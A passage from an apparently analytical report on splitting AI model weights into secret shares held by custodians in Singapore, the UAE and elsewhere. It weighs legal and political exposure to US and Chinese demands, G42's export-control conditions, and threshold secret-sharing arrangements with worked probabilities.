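In CNA's *2 men charged with fraud over alleged movement of Nvidia chips*, Singapore's home affairs minister says an anonymous tip-off prompted the investigation and no country requested it. The Ministry of Home Affairs' *Singapore’s Investigations into Alice Huang (Huang Le) and Megaspeed International Pte Ltd* (2026) states that Singapore "does not enforce unilateral export controls imposed by other countries", but expects companies to take them into account and does not condone using fraud to evade them.

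By July 2026 prosecutors had charged a fourth person and four companies in the case, and police had blocked the sale of a house worth about S$55 million, according to CNA's *S$55 million Good Class Bungalow seized* (2026). On 13 November prosecutors charged a fifth person, whose two companies had allegedly acquired 917 servers worth more than US$100 million. He and those companies are due back in court on 4 January 2027, according to Fakti.bg's *Fifth Defendant in Nvidia Chip Case in Singapore*. The Straits Times' *Nvidia chips case* reported in July that one of the main defendants and his companies intended to contest every charge. The reports on the case mention no verdict.

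For a custodian, how Singapore's police pursued the chip case matters more than the chips themselves. If a vault company misstated who would use American servers it bought, the police could investigate that as fraud, which would give them the arrestable offence they need to search the company's computers. In the chip case, they had seized 42 laptops, phones and computers within days of the first charges. The police could therefore seize a share stored on one of the vault's machines because of an unrelated purchase. Whether they could then pass it to American investigators would depend on Singapore's rules for legal assistance.

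Cooperation between Singapore and the United States has been unequal. Singapore has also been investigating Megaspeed, a local cloud company that allegedly diverted Nvidia chips to China. Singapore repeatedly asked the Justice Department and FBI for help with an American supplier, Super Micro, and says it received little. Teo declined to speculate about why. In *Singapore, US commit to continue discussions on Megaspeed case* (Garekar, 2026), a Singapore government spokesperson says only that both countries will keep discussing the case.

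Singapore let Megaspeed's former chief executive leave the country in February 2026, although US officials reportedly suspect her of spying for China. The police had held her passport for eight months. They decided they had too little evidence over the suspected false declarations, but warned her for giving them inaccurate information. The ministry says they never investigated her for espionage. Singapore seems to have acted on the evidence rather than simply following American suspicions, but nothing published shows that Washington had asked it to keep her.

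The American chip-licensing rule of November 2026 applies to Singapore despite the prosecutions and Pax Silica. The Vanguard USA reports that Washington may also respond to countries that tolerate evasion with import restrictions or by blacklisting entities from trade. Two Singapore ministries said they were studying the rule and exploring "trusted access for Singapore companies", according to The Business Times' *Singapore to ‘carefully’ study new US advanced semiconductor export controls*. Seeking chips from Washington makes it harder for Singapore to refuse other American requests.

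### The pull from Beijing

China is Singapore's largest trading partner in goods, and Singapore's trade is worth about three times its GDP. Beijing has used this dependence to put pressure on Singapore before. In November 2016, customs officers in Hong Kong seized nine armoured vehicles that Singapore's army was shipping home from training in Taiwan, which Beijing claims as its territory. Hong Kong returned the vehicles about two months later, and Singapore continued to train in Taiwan.

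A newer case involved a company instead of the government. Manus makes AI agents, programs that carry out tasks such as research and coding. Its founders started the company in China and moved it to Singapore in 2025. Meta, the American owner of Facebook, agreed to buy it that December for more than $2 billion. China opened an investigation, and on 27 April 2026 its economic planning agency ordered the parties to cancel the deal (Lim, 2026, *Beijing blocks US$2 billion sale of Singapore-based Manus to Meta*).

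The sale had apparently already closed, so the companies had to undo it. Meta cut Manus off from its internal data systems at the start of June, according to The Business Times' *Meta starts unwinding Singapore-based Manus deal by splitting operations, data* (2026). In August Manus announced that it would operate independently again. *Manus splits from Meta after China orders reversal of $2bn deal* (2026) reports that it also warned some users they might lose data they had generated with its product. An owner whose custodian went through such a break-up might lose its share even if no government had asked for it.

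Beijing based its authority on where the technology came from. IBTimes UK's *How China Stopped Meta's $2B+ Manus AI Deal* cites a report that the development teams were still in Beijing and Wuhan. It says China treats technology that Chinese teams develop in China as a domestic asset, wherever the parent company is registered. Chinese founders had hoped that moving to Singapore would keep both governments out of their business, a practice known as "Singapore-washing". Small (2026) says in *Meta Thought It Had a $2 Billion Deal for AI Startup Manus* that the order alarmed these founders and their investors.

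Manus is weak evidence that Beijing could obtain an American company's share. Beijing could pressure Manus through people and technology in China, without needing a Singaporean court. It would have much less leverage over a locally owned vault with no staff, property or large customers in China. An American owner should therefore check where the vault's managers and customers are, as well as where it is registered. A Chinese owner has a bigger problem, because Beijing could treat the share as Chinese technology and order the owner to bring it back to China.

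### Whether two good relationships make a state independent

Singapore's balancing between Washington and Beijing protects a share best when the two want opposite things. If Beijing asked for a share of an American model, Singapore would have strong reasons to refuse, because it could expect a furious reaction from Washington. But if Washington asked for the share, Beijing would have little reason to defend an American company's property against the American government, so Singapore could agree without much damage to its relations with China.

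For an American owner, Singapore is more likely to be independent of Beijing than of Washington. For a Chinese owner, the positions are reversed. Good relations with two rivals don't make a country independent of both, because the answer to a particular request may matter to only one of them.

Most of the available evidence fits both an independent legal system and one that yields to American pressure. Singapore charged the fifth defendant days after the Megaspeed affair became international news, which could be a response to American anger or just the next step in an investigation that was already 21 months old. A conviction would be equally ambiguous, since an independent court and one that wanted to please Washington might both convict. An acquittal that the government accepted while it was still asking for chip licences would be stronger evidence that the courts are independent.

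The owner would need to test the government's own independence differently, by seeing whether Singapore refuses a high-stakes request from one power under a published rule and maintains that refusal despite a real threat. Singapore would then need to apply the same rule to the other power. It would be a bad sign if Singapore began enforcing American export controls in return for chips, or if its officials started helping Beijing recover technology from companies that had moved to Singapore. None of these signs would reveal quiet deals between intelligence services.

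## The United Arab Emirates and the American security conditions

The United Arab Emirates (UAE) has more money and electricity to spend on AI than Switzerland or Singapore, and close ties with both Washington and Beijing. Over the past three years its leading AI company, G42, has given up Chinese equipment and accepted American supervision in return for American chips. None of the published conditions gives the US government access to a share. But G42's permission to buy chips expires on 6 April 2027 unless it becomes an American company or gets fresh approval, and an American company would be a poor custodian for an owner that fears Washington.

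### Money, power and a campus in Abu Dhabi

The UAE has pledged to invest $1.4 trillion in the United States. MGX, Abu Dhabi's AI investment fund, has backed OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI, according to EnterpriseAM's *A chip deadline and a war will test how much of its AI buildout the Gulf controls* (2026). If one of those companies placed a share in custody in Abu Dhabi, one of its own investors would hold it. The investment gives the UAE a reason to protect the model's value, but the UAE is also developing its own models.

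Electricity is the other attraction. *The United Arab Emirates’ AI Ambitions*, a study by the Washington think tank CSIS, cites a forecast that the UAE will be able to generate 26.6 gigawatts in 2030 and will use 21.2, leaving a surplus of 5.4. G42 is building a 5-gigawatt campus in Abu Dhabi, according to TNW's *G42 gave up Huawei, then let Washington watch its data centres*. At full load, the campus would use most of that surplus unless the country builds more power stations than the forecast assumed.

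Storage custody needs almost none of this, but the UAE stands out for computing custody. Each of Nvidia's GB300-generation processors has 288 gigabytes of fast memory, so about 28 of them could hold an 8-terabyte share of a trillion-parameter model. In November 2025 the US government cleared G42 to buy the equivalent of 35,000. A commercial service would need far more than 28, but G42 could plausibly spare them, while the operator of a Swiss research computer could not.

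The UAE has also stayed on good terms with both the United States and China. China is its largest trading partner, with $82 billion of non-oil trade in 2023. In July 2024 the Emirati and Chinese air forces trained together in Xinjiang, in western China. Two months later the United States named the UAE a Major Defense Partner, a status it has given only to the UAE and India.

### Who controls G42

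G42's chairman, Sheikh Tahnoun bin Zayed Al Nahyan, is the UAE's national security adviser and a brother of its president, and he oversees several of Abu Dhabi's state investment funds. TNW lists G42's investors as Mubadala, a state fund with $385 billion, the American private equity firm Silver Lake, and Microsoft, which has a seat on the board. G42's chief executive, Peng Xiao, gave up his American citizenship to become an Emirati citizen. Core42, the group's cloud and computing business, has its own entry in the American rules.

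G42 is an unusual custodian because its chairman is also the national security adviser, the official most likely to receive a quiet American request for a share. He could agree to the request as adviser and carry it out as chairman, and few other people would need to know. In Switzerland, an intelligence service that wanted a share would have to persuade a vault company or steal from it.

The same arrangement can work in an owner's favour. A manager at G42 is unlikely to hand over a share without the approval of the chairman, Sheikh Tahnoun, and an American prosecutor's routine demand would probably fail if he objected. But the owner would be relying on one man's judgment of what the UAE needs at the time. Abu Dhabi has a financial free zone whose courts apply English common law. They might help an owner enforce an ordinary custody contract, but they seem less likely to overrule Sheikh Tahnoun,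 who is also the national security adviser, on a matter he considered vital to the state.

An owner should also consider that the UAE, once it held one share, might use its hacking experience to try to steal a second. CSIS cites a *Wired* feature on years of hacking and surveillance by the Emirati government and DarkMatter, a company the government controlled. DarkMatter dissolved after a scandal in 2019, and G42 reportedly absorbed much of it.

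### From Huawei's removal to the first chips

American officials' main worry about G42 was its ties to China. The company had invested in Chinese technology firms and filled its data centres with equipment from the Chinese telecommunications company Huawei. A senior G42 representative told CSIS researchers that the company had sold its holdings in three Chinese firms, including TikTok's owner ByteDance, in November 2023. G42 also scrapped Chinese hardware that one representative valued at $1.7–2 billion, although a good part of it had already lost much of its value.

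Microsoft then invested $1.5 billion in G42 in April 2024. According to TNW, Microsoft gained the right to audit how G42 used the technology, and described the deal as backed by a binding agreement with the US and UAE governments. CSIS cites press reports that the deal bars G42 from using Microsoft's services or AI chips for surveillance. G42 also needs Microsoft's permission before it shares the technology with other governments or armed forces.

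The evidence that G42 removed its Chinese hardware is stronger than the evidence that it broke with Chinese business. Microsoft officials said their staff had visited G42's sites and seen the Huawei equipment being removed. G42's Chinese investments reportedly moved to Lunate, another Abu Dhabi fund that Sheikh Tahnoun oversees. CSIS also found it odd that Beijing hadn't complained in public, since it has retaliated when other countries removed Chinese equipment. CSIS suggested that the Chinese and Emirati governments might have a quiet understanding. For a custodian, Chinese hardware matters more than investments such as a stake in ByteDance, because a compromised network switch could help a spy copy the custodian's share of the weights.

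In May 2025, when President Trump visited the Gulf, the United States and the UAE agreed on a framework for cooperation on AI. *U.S. mulls letting UAE buy over a million leading Nvidia chips* (Hawkins, Leonard and Bartenstein, 2025) reported the terms under discussion that week. The UAE would be allowed to import 500,000 of the most advanced chips a year until 2027. G42 would get a fifth of them, and American companies building data centres in the UAE would get the rest. American firms would therefore run most of the new computing capacity, and an owner of AI weights worried about the US government would gain little by using those firms as custodians. The security conditions that would apply were still unclear.

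The first licences under the framework came in October 2025 and reportedly went to American companies' projects, not to G42. Just Security's *The Trump Administration Throws Gulf AI a Lifeline* (2026) says Commerce reportedly authorised sales only after pressing the UAE to deliver on its investment pledges. If so, one of the conditions was unrelated to China.

In November 2025, Commerce approved the sale to G42 of chips with the computing power of up to 35,000 GB300s, on condition that the company met "rigorous security and reporting requirements", according to Bloomberg Law's *US Approval for Advanced Chips Boosts UAE, Saudi AI Ambitions* (2025). Just Security estimates that these chips would fill a 100-megawatt data centre, or 2% of the planned campus. By July 2026, G42 had received only a first batch of unknown size.

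### The Regulated Technology Environment and the monitoring plan

G42 keeps its American chips inside what it calls the Regulated Technology Environment, which it developed with guidance from the US and UAE governments. According to G42, the environment includes controls on who can enter the site and log in, staff screening, continuous logging, and separation from its other systems. The controls follow NIST SP 800-53, a US government catalogue of security measures. The US State Department said after a meeting on 26 March 2026 that the environment was already operating, according to Bloomberg Law's *US, UAE to ‘Deepen’ AI Export Controls Talks After Joint Meeting* (2026).

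G42 also plans a "common operating picture", a continuous record of where its American chips are, who controls them and what they are doing. Jacob Helberg, a US undersecretary of state, told Congress in February 2026 that G42 had agreed to build it so that American officials could check that nobody was using the chips in breach of export rules. The following month, the State Department said more cautiously that G42 and its American partners were "exploring" the idea. G42 itself has announced only that it intends to build the record.

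The company hasn't published how it would verify a chip's location. One method engineers have proposed is to time a chip's reply to a signed message. Light travels about 200 kilometres per millisecond in optical fibre, so if a server in Abu Dhabi sends a message and gets the chip's reply within two milliseconds, the chip must be within about 200 kilometres. A smuggler could delay a reply but not speed it up, so a chip in Shanghai could not pass for one in Abu Dhabi unless somebody had extracted the secret key it uses to sign its replies.

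The plan's other technical element is cryptographic tracking of how G42 uses its computing clusters, which G42 describes as "secure token-level tracking and verification" of AI workloads. G42 doesn't say whether a token here is a piece of text that a model processes or a digital credential that authorises a job. If tokens are text, the system might count how much text each customer's model produced, but if they are credentials, it might only record that an authorised customer had started a job.

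### Which terms are public

| Condition | What the public can read | What it covers |
|---|---|---|
| Microsoft's 2024 agreement | Company statements and press reports | Audits, surveillance, sharing technology with other governments |
| May 2025 framework | Official announcements; the chip quota comes from press reports | Chips and investment |
| November 2025 approval | The number of chips and one phrase about security and reporting | Chips |
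| Regulated Technology Environment | A summary by G42 | Security of the sites that hold American chips |
| Common operating picture | G42's announcement and officials' remarks | Location, control and use of chips |
| July 2026 export rule | The full text | Chips and other goods on the US control list |

None of these public terms deals specifically with model weights. Microsoft's president, Brad Smith, did discuss them in connection with the company's investment, telling Reuters in May 2024 that a later phase could involve sending weights to the UAE. The company considered housing them in a separate, restricted part of the data centre. In G42's own documents, as CSIS describes them, the nearest provision is a promise to look closely at customers who train frontier models.

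A disk in an Abu Dhabi vault that has no American AI chips would therefore seem to fall outside the conditions. If the owner stored the share inside the Regulated Technology Environment, the guards and access controls would protect it along with the chips. The logs would also show when anyone touched it, but it is not publicly known whether American officials can read them.

A January 2026 memo from the Middle East Institute, a Washington research organisation, welcomes the November approval but asks Commerce to publish its security and reporting requirements so that companies know what they have to meet. A prospective customer for custody would also want these published, because it would need to know about any duty to report to Washington.

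### The July 2026 rule

On 10 July 2026 BIS moved the UAE into the favoured Country Group A:5, which also includes Switzerland. It also removed the UAE from two lists of countries that raise concerns, one about missiles and the other about chemical and biological weapons. The text of the change, published in the Federal Register as *Enhanced Favorable Treatment for the United Arab Emirates*, praises the UAE's help in the war with Iran and its growing system of export controls.

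The UAE's place in A:5 comes with restrictions that Switzerland's does not. American suppliers still need a licence to send advanced chips there unless the recipient and every end user are on an approved list, which has three parts:

- Emirati government agencies, including the armed forces;
- G42 and Core42;
- eight American companies and their subsidiaries: Amazon, Apple, Google, Meta, Microsoft, OpenAI, Oracle and xAI.

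State-owned companies don't qualify as government agencies, as Latham & Watkins' *US Eases Export Controls for the UAE* (2026) points out, so each needs its own approval. BIS promises a decision on new applicants within 30 days, after the commerce secretary consults the secretary of state and the president's national security adviser. The rule doesn't specify what an application must contain.

The government agencies and the American companies also get a broader exemption that covers many military and dual-use goods. The approval for G42 and Core42 covers only the chips and is the only one on the list with an expiry date.

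If an owner wanted an Emirati body to take custody of computing without having to become American, the option under the rule would be a government ministry. Choosing one would remove what little separation there is between the custodian organisation and the state.

The rule changes little for storage, since keeping a properly encrypted share in the UAE didn't count as an export even before it. The move to A:5 could matter if engineers had to work with readable weights and those weights needed a licence, because Emiratis now appear to qualify for the easier rules on sharing technology with A:5 nationals. But the UAE relies heavily on foreign workers, and BIS would look at those workers' own nationalities.

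When BIS rewrote the chip rules in November 2026, it kept the UAE's licence requirement and its approved list, and gave data-centre operators new duties. An operator that later starts renting large amounts of computing power to Chinese companies needs BIS's authorisation even for chips it has already installed, according to National Law Review. Suppliers must also keep records of how the operator checks its customers, including who owns or controls them. BIS says it may downgrade the export status of countries that tolerate evasion, so the UAE risks losing its place in A:5 as well as its chip supply.

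### The deadline of 6 April 2027

The approval for G42 and Core42 "shall automatically expire" on 6 April 2027 unless BIS issues a further notice. BIS explains that if the two companies have not become "U.S. companies" by then, they must apply again to keep their status. The explanation does not define "U.S. companies".

Just Security wrote in July that Emirati officials had reportedly promised to make G42 an American company, "mostly owned by U.S. investors". In September Bloomberg reported that G42 executives had held exploratory talks about selling a majority stake to American companies. TNW relayed the report but said it hadn't verified the talks and that G42 declined to discuss them. In late October June Park, a political economist at Singapore Management University, told EnterpriseAM that Abu Dhabi was more likely to try to keep its current status than to restructure G42 for it.

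No sale had followed by 4 November, when EnterpriseAM published *Will G42 become a US company?* (2026). G42 said it already had substantial ties to the United States, including American shareholders, and would comply with all applicable requirements. American export-control specialists told EnterpriseAM that they had never seen such a clause and didn't know how seriously to take it. They suggested that G42 might have to register in an American state, sell a majority to an American company, or put its sensitive operations under a separate American-controlled board.

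For custody, the differences between these outcomes are large. The table gives their likely effects, which depend partly on how American courts would treat the new structure:

| Outcome | Whom the US government could order to produce a share in Abu Dhabi | Value to an owner that fears Washington |
|---|---|---|
| BIS renews the approval and the ownership stays the same | Perhaps G42, if a court finds it has enough business in the United States | Some, until the next deadline |
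| G42 puts its American chips in a separate US-controlled company | That company, if it holds the share | Some, if the share stays with the Emirati part |
| An American company buys a majority of G42 | The new parent, and through it G42 | Very little |
| G42 itself becomes an American corporation | G42 directly | Very little |

G42 is within American reach even in the first of these cases. Its subsidiary Core42 is expanding a data centre in New York from 18 to 60 megawatts and has leased another 20 megawatts in Minneapolis. American authorities could try to use the CLOUD Act against G42, and a company with staff, customers and machines in the United States has a lot to lose by ignoring them. G42 already does badly by the standard that made a Swiss vault with no American business preferable to one with a New York branch.

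The owner could look for a smaller Emirati vault without those ties, which would not need BIS's approval to run a few disks. The owner should then check the equipment more carefully, because G42's removal of Chinese hardware does not guarantee that the rest of the country has done the same. CSIS notes that e&, a state-owned telecommunications company, signed a memorandum with Huawei on networks and data centres in February 2024, and agreed a $1 billion cloud deal with Amazon that October.

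### What reassurance about China costs

G42's concessions suggest that reassuring Washington about China generally makes a custodian less independent of Washington, though not all of the conditions fit this pattern.

Removing Huawei equipment, screening staff and logging access make it harder for any spy, including an American one, to reach a share. None of these steps gives the US government a legal right to the share. They reduce independence indirectly, because G42 could once turn to a Chinese supplier and now depends on American ones. EnterpriseAM notes that the UAE relies on Nvidia for almost all its access to advanced chips, and that chips from AMD and Qualcomm need the same American approval. A Microsoft executive told the CSIS researchers that exporting chips would "lock" the UAE into an American system. CSIS was sceptical, because a company as rich as G42 can hire engineers to move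 its software. But G42 would still need chips, and Huawei can't yet supply them on the scale it wants.

Reporting and monitoring are a more serious problem because they show American officials where G42's chips are, who is using them and therefore what the company would lose if its supply stopped. The power to stop that supply matters most. Xiao has estimated that a gigawatt of data centres and the infrastructure to power them costs $45 billion, so the full campus would cost about $225 billion. If Washington asked for a share in March 2027, a month before G42's approval was due to expire, the company would be weighing one customer's disk against the chips for that campus, and no storage fee could make up for losing those chips.

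American ownership would reduce independence the most, and it might not add much reassurance about China. An American parent could remove Chinese-linked managers or give inspectors access to company records. But Washington could get much of the same reassurance through monitoring, and EnterpriseAM raises the possibility that the administration simply wants a stake, as it did with the chipmaker Intel. Similarly, the investment pledges give the United States money and influence without making it any harder for China to steal a model.

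The July rule also offers a test in the other direction, because it removed some conditions. Just Security mainly objects that the security terms attached to earlier chip licences lapsed once approved buyers no longer needed licences. It says the US government now has "less visibility, legal authority, and freedom of maneuver in the Gulf", which may make model weights harder to protect from theft. An owner worried about Chinese spies should share that concern, while an owner that fears Washington would welcome the change, which is the trade-off the general rule predicts.

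The change was smaller than it looks, though, because Washington gave up only part of its supervision and kept the expiry date. Just Security also warned that Chinese companies could now rent computing power in the UAE without limit, but the November rule has since restored a limit. G42 has said it will maintain its safeguards.

### Chips are not shares

G42's defenders can reasonably reply that monitoring a chip does not reveal what is on a disk. The common operating picture would not show a stored share. In computing custody, it might show that G42 had run a long job for a particular customer, when the job ran and how many processors it used. The numbers in the job would still look random, and American officials could not combine them with another custodian's share just by monitoring the chips.

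Encryption strengthens the reply. G42 told the CSIS researchers that Core42's software encrypts everything stored on the Microsoft cloud it uses in the UAE, so a foreign government that ordered the cloud provider to produce the data would get it in unreadable form. For example, if an American court ordered Microsoft to hand over an owner's share under the CLOUD Act, American officials would still need the key from Core42 to read it.

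This works only if Microsoft cannot get the keys and Core42 refuses to provide them. It also fails if Core42 becomes an American company, because the court could then issue a second order requiring Core42 to hand over the keys. Andrew Leber, a political scientist at Tulane University, told EnterpriseAM that American ownership would "fatally compromise" G42's pitch to governments that want data centres beyond the reach of US law.

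The second part of the defence is that the UAE remains a sovereign state, whoever supplies its chips. In December 2021 it suspended talks on buying F-35 fighters, partly because the United States wanted to limit how it operated them. But it gave way that same year over a port near Abu Dhabi, where American officials warned that China was building a military facility. The UAE halted construction, though its officials denied that the site was military.

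The UAE's bargaining position has improved since then. It hosts American forces, which have become more important since the war with Iran began, and its investments matter to American AI companies. Microsoft and Silver Lake would lose money if G42 lost its chips, and both have influence in Washington. According to a *Wall Street Journal* report relayed by TNW, Sheikh Tahnoun approached the White House directly after the war began, and the new export status followed.

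The UAE could probably withstand the consequences of refusing a request for one share, but it is less clear that it would want to. It used its influence to get chips, and refusing would put some of them at risk to protect a foreign company's file. An Emirati law could bar shares from leaving the country without a court's approval, much as the country's health-data law generally keeps medical records there. Such a law would give G42 a formal reason to refuse, but the leaders who adopted it could also make an exception.

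### Why supporters' evidence can worry an owner

Supporters of the partnership argue that it keeps the Gulf on American technology and under American security standards. In the Middle East Institute's memo, Mohammed Soliman describes a secure environment, approved by the US government, from which American companies can serve Asia and Africa. He also told EnterpriseAM that the Gulf states will gain autonomy over time through cheap energy, capital and open-source models. Talal Al Kaissi, who runs Core42, argues that the UAE's new export status will strengthen AI security (Combs, 2026).

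Emirati officials made the same case to the CSIS researchers in private. One said that the UAE had put "all our eggs in one basket working with the U.S." This answer is persuasive to an American official who fears that China will get the chips, but discouraging to an owner that wants a custodian to turn the US government away.

Another strategist told the same visitors that a complete break with China was "anathema" to Emirati policymakers. The two remarks are compatible if the UAE means to side with Washington on AI and keep trading with Beijing in everything else. In that case, its balancing between the two powers wouldn't help with model weights, because it wouldn't extend to AI.

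Critics doubt that the safeguards would stop China. The CSIS team toured one of G42's data centres in late 2024 and found nothing to contradict the company's claim that security there matched American commercial standards. But the team questioned whether security at that level, in either country, could withstand an attack by a determined state. It cited RAND's finding that protecting weights requires far stronger security than AI companies and cloud providers have. The tour is also fairly weak evidence of G42's security, because the visitors could not check most of the controls and the Emirati government paid some members' travel costs, though it had no say in the study.

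Another criticism is about how the two governments make decisions. Months before the chip approvals, a company linked to Sheikh Tahnoun bought 49% of World Liberty Financial, a Trump family cryptocurrency venture. Democratic lawmakers have asked whether the purchase influenced the approvals. Helberg rejected the suggestion that it did, and TNW notes that nobody has made a finding of improper conduct. Even if everyone behaved properly, the owner of the weights still has a problem, because a few people settle chips, investments and military cooperation together. They could include a share held by an Emirati custodian in a deal whose terms the owner never sees.

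### The risk from the war with Iran

A custodian also has to keep its share from being destroyed. In March 2026 Iranian strikes hit two of Amazon's data centres in the UAE. Amazon said in September that it could not restore data customers had kept only in one of its zones there. In a 2-of-3 scheme, an owner that lost its Emirati share this way would depend on both remaining shares until it issued new ones.

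Close ties with the United States may have made the danger worse. Iran's Revolutionary Guard said it attacked an Amazon site in Bahrain because the site supported American military intelligence, and it has also threatened the part of the Abu Dhabi campus that G42 is building with OpenAI. A small vault elsewhere in the country would be a less obvious target. The owner could also keep a second copy of the Emirati share at another site, but thieves would then have two places to look for it, and both copies would still count as one share under the same government.

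## Whether an arrangement of shares can escape the dilemma

Switzerland, Singapore and the UAE would each probably refuse some American requests and grant others. An owner that can't find one dependable custodian might still combine several undependable ones, as long as they don't all fail at once. The owner then has to work out which custodians would act together, because a threshold only sets how many must take part.

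### Adversary structures

In a 4-of-5 scheme, any three custodians who pool their shares learn nothing, and any four can read the model, whichever countries they are in. Cryptographers can be more exact by using an adversary structure, which lists every set of participants that might cheat together. A secure scheme has to withstand any one set on the list. *General Adversaries in Unconditional Multi-party Computation*, by Fitzi, Hirt and Maurer, traces the idea to two papers on secret sharing from 1987 and 1988, which replaced the threshold with a list of the sets that may recover the secret. Martin Hirt and Ueli Maurer of ETH Zurich extended it to joint computation in 1997.

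Suppose that an owner has custodians in Britain, Canada, Australia, Switzerland and Singapore, and expects the first three to follow the US government as a group. If each custodian holds one share, the threshold has to be at least four to keep that group out, and the owner loses the model if any two shares are destroyed or stay locked up. The owner could instead use a 2-of-3 scheme in which Britain, Canada and Australia all hold copies of the first share, Switzerland holds the second and Singapore the third. The three allies together have only one share. If Switzerland refuses and fires destroy two of the allied copies, the owner can still recover the model from the last copy and Singapore's share. The drawbacks are that Switzerland and Singapore could rebuild the model by themselves, and that a spy could steal the first share from any of three places.

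Custodians also differ in what it takes to win them over. Garay, Johnson and colleagues observe in *Resource-based Corruptions and the Combinatorics of Hidden Diversity* that corrupting different participants may take different resources. If two states would each give up a share for a small tariff cut and a third only for a defence guarantee, a government willing to offer only tariff cuts can win over the first two but not the third. The owner's list would then include the first two as a set, but no set containing the third.

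No arrangement of shares can guarantee both secrecy and recovery in every case. The owner fears that some sets of custodians will hand their shares to the home government and that others will withhold theirs. If one set withholds, the custodians outside it must be able to recover the model. But if all of those custodians might yield to the home government, that government can recover the model too. So the owner can have both secrecy and recovery only if no set that might yield, combined with a set that might withhold, includes every custodian. Whenever this condition holds, the owner can achieve both by allowing recovery by any group that includes everyone outside one of the sets that might withhold.

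If every custodian is either a friend that yields to Washington or a rival that withholds its share from the owner, no arrangement works, however many shares there are. At least one custodian has to do neither, though it can be a different one in each crisis. If Switzerland and Singapore might each yield, but never both at once, the owner doesn't need to know in advance which of them will refuse.

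Computing custody has similar limits. Hirt and Maurer's *Player simulation and general adversary structures in perfect multiparty computation* (2002) covers protocols that stay secure against unlimited computing power. If custodians follow the protocol but may spy, they can jointly compute any function only if no two sets on the list together include every custodian. If they may also tamper, the same must hold for any three sets. When there are two custodians and each might spy alone, the two sets together include everyone, so the custodians in the earlier multiplication example needed a third party to deal the random numbers, unless they were willing to rely on ciphers that a powerful enough computer could break.

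Fitzi and colleagues show that a scheme can treat spying and tampering differently. Three custodians can compute safely, with a negligible chance of error, when the first might spy and the second or third might tamper, as long as only one of them turns bad. This would suit an owner with one custodian in a friendly state, which might spy but has no reason to tamper, and two in states it trusts less. For some lists of which custodians might spy or tamper, however, the length of every secure protocol grows exponentially with the number of custodians. That would matter less for nine custodians, which form only 512 possible sets, than for ninety.

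### How treaties join countries together

To draw up its list, the owner needs evidence about which states cooperate. One of the closest studies is about Tor, a network that hides who is communicating with whom by sending traffic through a chain of relays. An observer who sees the first and last links of the chain can match the traffic and identify both ends. As in a 2-of-2 scheme, the observer needs two pieces, and two countries can each supply one.

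*20,000 In League Under the Sea* (Jaggard, Johnson and colleagues, 2015) studied how much more such an observer could see through mutual legal assistance treaties, like the Swiss-American one on criminal matters. Earlier work on trust in Tor had assumed that each relay has an independent chance of compromise, but a treaty between two countries would undermine that assumption.

The researchers took 559 bilateral treaties in force and built a hypothetical adversary by a partly random method. It consisted of Australia, Spain, Guatemala, Japan and Singapore. They then used recorded internet routes from 57 Tor relays to estimate how many paths the adversary could observe at both ends:

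| Help from treaty partners | Paths exposed |
|---|---|
| None | 1.9% |
| A partner watches one end while the five countries watch the other | 24.8% |
| A partner that can watch both ends by itself passes on the results | 66.0% |
| Both kinds of help | 73.7% |

Even if each partner had only a 50% chance of cooperating, the median result with both kinds of help was 31.7%. The effect depended heavily on who the partners were. A second hypothetical adversary, a group of 14 countries and territories such as Albania, Djibouti and Sierra Leone, also had partners, but together they exposed only 0.6% of paths.

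*20,000 In League Under the Sea* also measured how much undersea cable capacity each country could reach directly or through its treaty partners. Landlocked Switzerland has no undersea cables of its own, but it was one of eleven countries that could reach at least three quarters of the total. A share in Zurich is therefore probably linked by treaty to many of the other places where an owner might put one.

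These figures don't apply to model weights, because the data are from around 2013 and 2014 and a treaty on criminal evidence doesn't oblige a state to help another government acquire a useful model. The United States and China were both treaty partners of the first adversary and have had a legal assistance agreement with each other since 2001, but nobody would expect them to pool shares because of it.

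A list of treaties can also miss real cooperation. The researchers counted only direct partners, though a government can ask a partner to use that partner's treaties with other countries. *Recent Trends in Cross-Border Data Access by Law Enforcement Agencies* (2023) reports more than 800 legal assistance treaties signed worldwide, but describes police forces also sharing data they obtained under their own domestic procedures. Officials can also use a treaty dishonestly, even if the governments signed it for good reasons. Cortes (2015), who compiled the treaty database for the Tor study, imagines a corrupt Australian agency hunting a whistleblower whose messages to a journalist in New York pass through Canada, Finland and Malaysia. The agency exploits the treaties between the countries in what she calls an "MLAT cartel" attack (MLAT stands for mutual legal assistance treaty).

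An owner would therefore have to consider treaties alongside intelligence ties, military dependence and chip supplies. *Representing Network Trust and Using It to Improve Anonymous Communication* (2014), an earlier version of the Tor study, suggests a way to organise these risks in a diagram. Hostile governments would go in the top layer, their treaties in the second, and the countries those treaties oblige to help in the third, with risk passing down from each layer to the next. The 2015 version combines the risks by assuming that a country stays safe only if every route to it fails. If Washington had a 10% chance of getting a custodian's share through a treaty, 5% through intelligence contacts and 6% through a trade threat, the share would stay safe with probability 0.9 × 0.95 × 0.94, or about 80%.

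The method works badly when one event makes another less likely. This is a drawback when modelling a rival, because American pressure that persuades friendly governments might make China more determined to refuse.

### What a rival adds and what it costs

Suppose, for illustration, that three neutral custodians must all agree before anyone can recover the model, and that each yields to the home government with probability 0.2. If they decide independently, the probability that the home government can recover the model is 0.2 × 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.008.

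If there is also a 0.1 probability that some common pressure, such as a threat to cut off chips, moves all three, the home government's chance rises to 0.1 + 0.9 × 0.008 = 0.107, about 13 times as high. More neutral custodians would hardly help, since a fourth would lower it only to 0.101.

If the owner replaces one neutral custodian with a rival that yields with probability 0.02 even under that pressure, the home government's chance falls to 0.1 × 0.02 + 0.9 × 0.0008 = 0.0027, about a fortieth of what it was. The 0.0008 is 0.2 × 0.2 × 0.02.

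Giving the rival a share makes it easier for the rival to steal the weights. Suppose it can steal each share it doesn't hold independently with probability 0.1. If it held no share, it would have to steal all three, and the probability of success would be 0.001. If it holds one, it needs only the other two, and the probability rises to 0.01. The rival can also block recovery by itself, because every quorum needs its share.

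A lower threshold removes this veto, but it also removes most of the benefit of using a rival:

| Custodians | Threshold | Home government succeeds | Rival steals the model | Can the rival block recovery alone? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Three neutrals | 3 | 0.107 | 0.001 | No, it holds no share |
| Two neutrals and a rival | 3 | 0.0027 | 0.01 | Yes |
| Three neutrals | 2 | 0.194 | 0.028 | No, it holds no share |
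| Two neutrals and a rival | 2 | 0.142 | 0.19 | No |

With a threshold of two, common pressure gives the home government both neutral shares, which are enough to recover the model without the rival's share. Including the rival therefore reduces the home government's chance of recovering the model by only about a quarter, while the rival gets as large a head start in stealing it as in the earlier 2-of-3 example. At any threshold, if the neutrals can recover the model without the rival, the home government's chance can't fall below 0.1, the probability of common pressure, and if they can't, the rival has a veto over recovery.

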